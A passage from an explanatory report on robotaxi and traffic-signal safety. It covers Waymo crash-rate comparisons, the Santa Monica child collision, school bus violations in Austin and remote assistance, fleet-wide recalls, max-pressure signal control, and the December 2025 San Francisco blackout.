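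The results for categories with fewer crashes are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on only two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only three, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's newer figures for cyclists are far more favourable and cover five times the distance, but no outside group appears to have repeated that comparison.

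The studies differ most over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers. They used human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's own comparison gives more weight to the dense city centre. The human drivers in their study had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's figure for human drivers.

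Waymo's recent injury rates are still below these lower human rates, by 47% in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. The comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that would never be reported to the police. It is also only a rough check, because the two sets of figures cover different years. It suggests that the choice of benchmark can reduce Waymo's advantage considerably but is unlikely to account for all of it.

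No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for this kind of study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and so can include every company. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 23% and 46% of the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 19% and 56%.

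In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often. The ratio was similar when Jang left out Waymo, but so few crashes remained that the margin of error is wide. The ratio does not measure how often other companies' cars crash, because a fleet could have the same ratio as Waymo and crash five times as often.

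### Can the comparison be trusted?

Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and Waymo both supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports. A company would find it hard to hide a crash that injured someone, but it can describe one in a flattering way. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' descriptions identified seven of the 26. The descriptions also often left out injuries, airbags or police that the same reports recorded elsewhere.

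This is a bigger problem for Teoh and colleagues, who had to judge severity largely from the descriptions, than for Waymo's own comparison, which uses recorded injuries and airbag deployments. Insurance claims are a useful check because the people who make them have good reason to report damage. A study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

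Critics also object that the average human driver is a poor standard because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Streetsblog (2026) calls it a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe. The Swiss Re study partly addresses the objection about the average driver by comparing Waymo with newer cars, and the reductions fell only to 86% and 90%.

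A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. If their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs. They would need to be more than five times as safe as average to match Waymo. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there. Waymo says that public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are still too limited for a full comparison.

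The two groups also drive in different conditions. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Both studies leave out freeways for both groups, and Waymo's weighting by district removes some of the remaining difference. Neither study adjusts for time of day, which could make Waymo's record look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night, when many people take taxis. None of Waymo's main cities has much snow, so the results provide no evidence about winter driving in snowier places.

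Empty cars are a more serious complication, because about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen just as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result. But the risk in an occupied car matters most to a passenger deciding whether to ride, and no published mileage separates occupied cars from empty ones.

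This record also comes from earlier versions of the software than the one on the road today. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety technology, that recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown, and that it evaluates each new version before release. The point about recent miles is sound. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The total for those areas had reached 262.7 million by the end of June 2026, so about 35% of the miles date from the first half of that year.

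Waymo's fleet now drives about 15 million miles a month, which is enough to notice a bad update within weeks if it causes many injuries. At its present rate, the fleet has about ten injury crashes a month. A version twice as dangerous would have about 20, a number the current version would rarely reach by chance. But human drivers would have only about three serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a month of driving is too little to show whether a version is better than people at avoiding them.

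A fleet can average far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly make a mistake that few humans would. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars that illegally passed school buses in Austin are another example.

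### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. At about 8:30 a.m. the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving away empty. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

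Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe the modelled driver as never impaired and always watching the hazard, and acknowledge that no real driver is like this all the time. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps whichever turns out best, although a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

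The model sets a demanding standard for how a car reacts after another road user does something surprising, but it doesn't assess whether the car should already have been going more slowly. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful driver would have slowed down amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another street, and so avoided the panic stop.

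Rough arithmetic supports him. If a car brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The modelled human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, so Waymo's claimed advantage amounts to braking 0.3 seconds sooner at 17 mph.

If the Waymo had been going at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped in 3.2 metres, just short of the girl. A human who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would also have stopped in time from 11 mph. These figures don't account for a slower car arriving later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. Still, driving 2 mph slower could have mattered as much as reacting faster.

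The Waymo probably did better than a typical driver would have, but worse than a very careful one. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers near schools, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into Koopman's question, whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video so that others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged. Without the video, outsiders cannot check the inputs to Waymo's own 14 mph estimate.

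### Why Tesla's record needs a different scale

Tesla offers drivers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and also operates robotaxis. Because a driver supervises the Level 2 system, its crash rate measures how well the two perform together. For example, if the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, the cars will crash once every million miles, compared with once every 10,000 miles if nobody supervised the same software.

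Drivers also choose when to use the software. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. If they use the software on freeways for 80% of its miles, and it is exactly as safe as they are on each type of road, its average will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. It will appear 36% safer even though it prevents no crashes. Waymo's comparison avoids this problem by matching roads and districts.

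Raw crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The most favourable outside judgement comes from the online insurer Lemonade, which examined Tesla's data and cut its rates by 50% for driving with Tesla's system on, as Axios reported in February 2026. Lemonade has money at stake, so its decision deserves some weight. But an insurer only needs to estimate the cost of claims for a supervised car, and that estimate does not show that the software could drive alone.

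Tesla's early robotaxi miles are not directly comparable with Waymo's. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car, so the crash record from those miles reflects both the software and the employee, whereas Waymo's figures exclude miles with a human driver on board. A fair comparison would need Tesla's unsupervised miles, separated by city, and the crashes that occurred during them. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to.

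About 920,000 unsupervised miles in Austin without an injury crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's robotaxis have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers. This is based on Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there, which is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars in Austin average nearly two million miles between injury crashes. If Tesla's are as good, they would have a reasonable chance of driving 920,000 miles without one on the first attempt.

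## School buses in Austin and the limits of remote human help

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly broke that rule. Waymo traced the early cases to a software fault and updated the whole fleet in November 2025. On 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed another bus, this time after a human agent gave it a wrong answer.

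### The morning of 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video of the incident. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

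An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

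Human drivers committed five of the six violations, and there was no crash. Until the agent replied, the Waymo had behaved better than the other cars that passed. If nobody had answered, it might have stayed there until the bus left, although Waymo says its cars usually resolve such questions without help before an answer arrives.

### From Atlanta to the recall

The earlier violations began with a software update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other "priority vehicles". With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing either part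 alone might not have revealed the problem.

Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the agency opened its investigation based on a single media report of the incident. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. At the end of the month a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and all the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

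On 5 November, Waymo told Austin's school district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that it had documented 19 violations, five of them after that letter. In one case, the car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This would have halted the service for more than eight hours on a school day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it planned to suspend service during those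 hours and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The five late violations are weaker evidence against the update than the district suggested, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of those cars may not have had the update yet. Waymo's reassurance was also premature, since it came on the first day of the rollout.

Waymo announced in early December that it would file a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its updated cars already handled school buses better than human drivers. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. It required no further work on the cars, because Waymo owned them all and had updated them three weeks earlier.

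### Violations after the update

School Transportation News reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The NTSB's investigation also covers a Waymo that passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another case, from 25 March.

It is hard to tell from the district's count whether the update helped. In the autumn the district recorded 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. It recorded five more between 20 November and mid-January, a period with roughly five weeks of classes. At the autumn rate there would have been seven or eight, but chance would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. Judging Waymo's claim about human drivers also requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered,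 and that number does not seem to be public.

NHTSA can order a recall if a company does not file one. On 6 November 2026, it opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished rolling out the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

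This is surprising, because 19 of the first 24 violations in Austin had happened by 20 November. NHTSA must have counted incidents that the district did not, or left out some that the district counted. Outsiders cannot check, because the total is marked confidential in NHTSA's filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being ticketed.

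The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. Philip Koopman, the driverless car specialist who criticised Waymo's speed in Santa Monica, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

The investigators may find more than one cause. The November update was meant to keep cars from moving off to make way for a bus. It may have worked as intended on the morning of 12 January, since the Waymo stayed where it was until the agent answered. The recall report did not mention wrong answers from remote staff.

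### How remote assistance works

Few people outside the industry knew much about remote assistance until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven companies. The driverless truck company Aurora replied that its staff advise the trucks but cannot drive them (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies mostly gave the same answer.

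According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, and the system assigns it to a free agent qualified for that type of question. Agents do not watch over particular cars. An agent might check whether a passenger has left a mess or suggest a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the car keeps driving or waits in the meantime. The car can then use or reject the answer, and the agent becomes free for other requests. Some agents also handle emergencies. After the Santa Monica crash, one in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

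Remote agents can see different things depending on the company. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car is about to do. Motional's staff have access to the car's outside cameras and sensors, and can approve or change the car's plan. Waymo says only that different requests need different tools. The NTSB has not yet described what the agent in Novi was looking at.

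Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked.

These numbers show little about how often the cars need help. If each request took 20 seconds and the agents worked without pause, they could answer one request for every two miles driven, but the true rate may be far lower. Averages also don't show peaks in demand, such as the one during the San Francisco blackout that overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

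Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and cannot return to live work without more training. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences and learn US road rules. The team that handles collisions and talks to the police is entirely in the US. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice.

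The table lists what the companies told Markey and his staff about where their agents work, what they can do, and how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent.

| Company | Location of agents | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, up to 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
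| Nuro | US | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, but US staff can make a stopped car creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | US | No | Up to 333 |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also declined to describe any crash or near miss in which remote advice had played a part, saying the details were confidential. Its letter, sent five weeks after the Austin incident, does not mention that incident. Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

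The Austin case gives little support to his report's view that distance and foreign licences deserve much of the blame. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's rules required them to hold a driving licence. Signal delay matters a great deal to someone steering remotely, because a car at 35 mph travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds, but the car in Austin was stationary.

### Why the human check failed

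All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo cites a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the advice conflicts with something the sensors detect. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question instead of suggesting a route. The software could not determine whether the bus had active signals, and the agent answered that it did not. Once the software used that answer, it probably had no reason to treat the road ahead as closed. Markey's office is right that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance.

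The reason the agent said "No" is still unknown. The image may have been poor. The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so an agent who could not make out the lights might have answered "No" when "I can't tell" would have been more accurate. Other cars driving past could have led the agent to think the bus was not loading. Waymo measures how quickly its agents answer as well as how accurately, which may encourage them to hurry.

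Even a very reliable agent's "No" can be wrong quite often when a car's cameras suggest that a bus has its signals on. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are on and agents answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have their signals on, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. The other 100 buses have their signals off, and agents correctly answer "No" for 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, would send a car past a bus that is loading children. The software should therefore weigh the agent's answer against the camera evidence, because one person's "No" is not enough here.

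### What could have kept the car in place

Waymo could ask a second agent before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If the two agents made their mistakes independently, they would be wrong in only about 0.4% of the cases in this example where both answered "No". But two people looking at the same unclear image tend to make the same mistake, as SMART's three groups of reviewers might. A different camera angle, or an image taken a few seconds later, could help more than a second person.

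Even a 0.4% chance that the bus is loading may be too high. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when that chance falls below about 0.1%. That favours having the car wait by default until its own cameras show the stop arms folded and the lights off, or the bus drives away.

This would have caused very little disruption on 12 January. The Waymo was on the other side of the road, so it was not blocking the bus, and the law required the drivers behind it to wait too. However, a broken-down bus with its lights flashing could hold up a car for a long time. Waymo could refer long waits to its senior agents, who already handle the more complex cases.

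A related option is to let either the car or the agent keep the car stopped, so that it moves only when both agree. An agent could then correct software that had missed a bus, but could not overrule software that had detected one. Patriot missile crews have faced the reverse problem, in which a person has seconds to reject a machine's label. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. It could also feed the cars false answers in simulation and count how often they act on those answers.

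The school district's demand was blunter, but it would have prevented this violation, since 7:55 a.m. falls within the hours it listed. Waymo might have more readily accepted a narrower version, such as keeping its cars off streets with bus stops when buses are due.

### The same fault in thousands of cars

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with roadside barriers and other stationary obstacles, according to askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. The table lists five later recalls, including the school bus recall.

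| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Updated all cars by 17 November |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive into floodwater on faster roads | Restricted service in bad weather and changed maps by 20 April, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Left the freeways, then updated all cars by 29 June |
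| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Left the freeways, with no final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Reportedly updated already |

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that five cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Human drivers also misread cones, but for different reasons and at different times.

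The advantage is that one update can correct every car. The school bus update reached the whole fleet in 12 days and the construction zone update in 13. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the same process can spread a fault just as widely, as the August 2025 release did. The rollout meant to prevent further violations ended eight weeks after the first known one.

Several of these faults seem to lie in how the software ranks its goals, which better cameras would not correct. In front of school buses, it prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped. On faster roads, a car that had detected a flooded lane "may slow but not stop", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On freeways, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and at other times entered one because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

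Waymo was more willing to restrict its service over floods and freeways than over school buses. On 20 April an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road*, 2026). By the end of that day, all the affected cars had new weather limits and maps (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). In Waymo's defence, it already had an update for the school bus fault when the district made its demand, but no complete remedy for the flood and freeway problems. Suspending freeway service probably also costs Waymo less than suspending service during both rush hours.

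An update can correct one form of a problem and miss the next, as Waymo's freeway recalls show. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it improved how they responded to closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area entered construction zones in a different way. The June update was supposed to cover both problems, but in November Waymo filed another recall over 11 entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the companion recall, for cars that moved off while police were directing traffic by hand.

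California had barred Waymo from its freeways a few days earlier, after three cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame, as reported in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that it is still developing a remedy. Its June measures had given remote agents more scope to help a car that strays into a construction zone. Such a car may be moving fast among road workers, so an agent would have less time to answer correctly than the agent in Novi had.

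## AI-timed traffic lights and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at them, waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Three months later, about a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on Wuhan's roads in one evening. Both fleets had a cautious fallback that made sense for one car but caused trouble when many cars used it at once.

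Software also controls the traffic lights. A signal controller has a much simpler job than a driverless car and, unlike the car, has a separate safety device that can overrule it whatever the software does.

### How software times a signal

The simplest signals repeat a fixed plan, such as 40 seconds of green for the main road and 20 for the side street. Adaptive systems change the timing as traffic changes. Two early ones, SCOOT and SCATS, collect data from detectors across a network, adjust many junctions together and send each one its new settings. Two others, OPAC and RHODES, predict when vehicles will arrive, choose the best timing for the period ahead and keep recalculating.

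*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of these designs. They need more communication and computing as the network grows, a central failure can disrupt signals over a wide area, and traffic forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

Max-pressure control needs no central computer or forecast. Each junction uses data only on its own queues and those on the streets its traffic will enter next. The idea came from radio networks, where engineers used it in 1992 to decide which link should transmit. Two groups independently adapted it to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013.

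Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go north and 20 to go east. The street ahead has a queue of 5 cars for the northbound traffic and 18 for the eastbound. The "pressure" in each direction is the number of waiting cars minus the queue ahead, which is 15 for northbound and 2 for eastbound, so the northbound cars get the green. A controller that counted only the waiting cars would rank the two directions equally. If it gave the eastbound cars the green and the street ahead of them could hold only 20 cars, two could enter and the rest of the green would be wasted, or a third driver would get stuck in the middle of the junction.

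When drivers take different turnings, the controller averages the queues ahead. If 70% of the cars are heading for a street with 5 cars waiting and 30% for one with 15, the queue ahead counts as 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8. In symbols, the pressure of a movement from street *l* to street *m* is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, k) × x(m, k)

Here x is the number of cars waiting for a movement, and r is the share of drivers on street *m* who go on to street *k*. For each set of movements that can have green together, the controller multiplies each movement's w by how fast cars can flow through it and adds up the results. It then picks the set with the highest total.

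The gap between the queues is a good measure because long queues are the ones that grow out of control. Adding up the squares of all the queue lengths gives long queues more weight, so one queue of 20 counts for more than two queues of 10. Moving one car north changes 20² + 5² = 425 into 19² + 6² = 397, a fall of 28. Moving one car east changes 20² + 18² = 724 into 19² + 19² = 722, a fall of only 2. By always choosing the larger fall, the controller keeps any queue from growing without limit, provided that some timing plan could have coped with the traffic. It needs no forecast of how much traffic will come.

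### Where the guarantee stops

The proof unrealistically assumes that cars reach the next queue instantly, every turning has its own lane, the share of drivers who take each turning never changes, and a queue takes up no space. On a real street, a long queue can block the junction behind it, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Al Asif and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually test the method's stability in traffic simulations, with a limited number of traffic levels. The assumption about turning shares may matter less than it seems. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022), itself a simulation study, cites earlier work in which control was no worse when the software estimated the shares. Al Asif and colleagues still warn that bad estimates can hurt performance, since the shares shift when an accident sends drivers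 another way.

Changing the lights also wastes time, which hardly matters in a radio network. If each change wastes five seconds, a controller loses a third of the hour by switching after every 10 seconds of green, but only a tenth by switching after every 45.

A bigger problem for the public is that some people can be left waiting. If three cars are waiting on a side street with a clear road ahead, and the pressure on the main road never drops below 8, the basic version gives them no green light until more cars join them. Cyclic versions deal with this by giving each movement a turn in every cycle and using pressure to divide the green time. The calculation leaves out pedestrians unless the designers add them, and then someone has to decide how many waiting cars one waiting pedestrian should count as.

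The same difficulty is harder to see in a learned controller. In a 2010 experiment that Al Asif and colleagues describe, the central junction used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, while neighbouring junctions simply gave the green light to the longest queue. Designers have to choose the score that a learned controller is trained to improve. If the score is total waiting time, stopping 30 cars on the main road for 10 seconds adds 300 car-seconds, while releasing three side-street cars a minute earlier removes only 180, so the controller will learn to leave the side-street cars waiting.

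A city engineer can use the queue counts to show a resident why max-pressure control made the side street wait, but would need access to the supplier's software to check a neural network.

Both kinds of controller depend on their detectors. If a faulty detector reports 20 cars on an empty street with a clear road ahead, the pressure there is 20, higher than the real 15 in the earlier example. No cars leave, so the false count never falls and the street keeps its green until a time limit ends it. A detector stuck at zero can leave real cars waiting at a red light. Anyone who could send false vehicle positions could cause either error deliberately, and the risk will grow if cities adopt newer designs that rely on data from connected cars. A sensible precaution is to return to a fixed plan when a count looks impossible.

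### The device that overrules the controller

Bad signal timing causes delays, but showing green in two crossing directions at once can cause fatal crashes. Signal cabinets therefore contain a conflict monitor, an independent unit that checks which lights are actually on. If conflicting traffic movements have green at the same time, the monitor overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing red, so that drivers stop and take turns.

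This is a runtime monitor, which engineers would also like to have for learned software in cars and aircraft. It works well here because the dangers are easy to specify. A junction with eight movements has 28 pairs, and an engineer can mark each pair as compatible or clashing. There are only 256 combinations of green and not green (2⁸), so a technician could test them all. The monitor works the same way whether a timer, the max-pressure rule or a neural network chose the lights. A junction also has a fairly safe state to fall back on, unlike an aircraft in flight.

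These are good reasons to worry less about learned control of traffic signals than of aircraft. But the monitor cannot detect that a side street never gets a green light. And if a power cut leaves a signal dark, it cannot flash red, so safety depends on how drivers, or driverless cars, behave at the junction.

### The afternoon of 20 December

The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car first sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

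The table combines Waymo's account with the city's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
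| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo later blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours of the blackout. But the city's emergency director told a hearing in March that trouble with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and dispatchers were already calling Waymo's hotline at around 3 p.m. Both accounts could be true if the early cases were few or had causes other than dark signals.

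Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, because Waymo let passengers finish their trips and the empty cars then had to park or drive back to a depot, often through more dark junctions. Waymo also told the hearing that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

### Why the requests piled up

Requests for help queue much as aircraft do at a busy airport. If 25 requests about dark signals arrive each minute and agents can answer only 20, then after 20 minutes 100 cars will be waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes for its answer. The waiting cars also hold up others.

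The totals make the backlog puzzling, however. Waymo's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each answer took 30 seconds, the 70 or so agents on duty could in principle have given 8,400 answers in an hour, enough to confirm every crossing that day. Perhaps the answers took far longer, few of the agents could handle that kind of question, or the requests came in a very sudden burst. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the number of requests.

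Some requests may also have failed to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention the networks. More agents would shorten a queue of requests but would not help a car that has lost its connection.

At the March hearing, members of the city's Board of Supervisors objected that some of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference. That seems right on the evidence so far, because an agent in San Francisco could not have answered sooner with hundreds of requests ahead in the queue.

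Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman as saying that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the design required each car to wait for an answer however long it took, and managers could have foreseen that a big power cut would leave hundreds of cars waiting at once.

### How much the cars added to the gridlock

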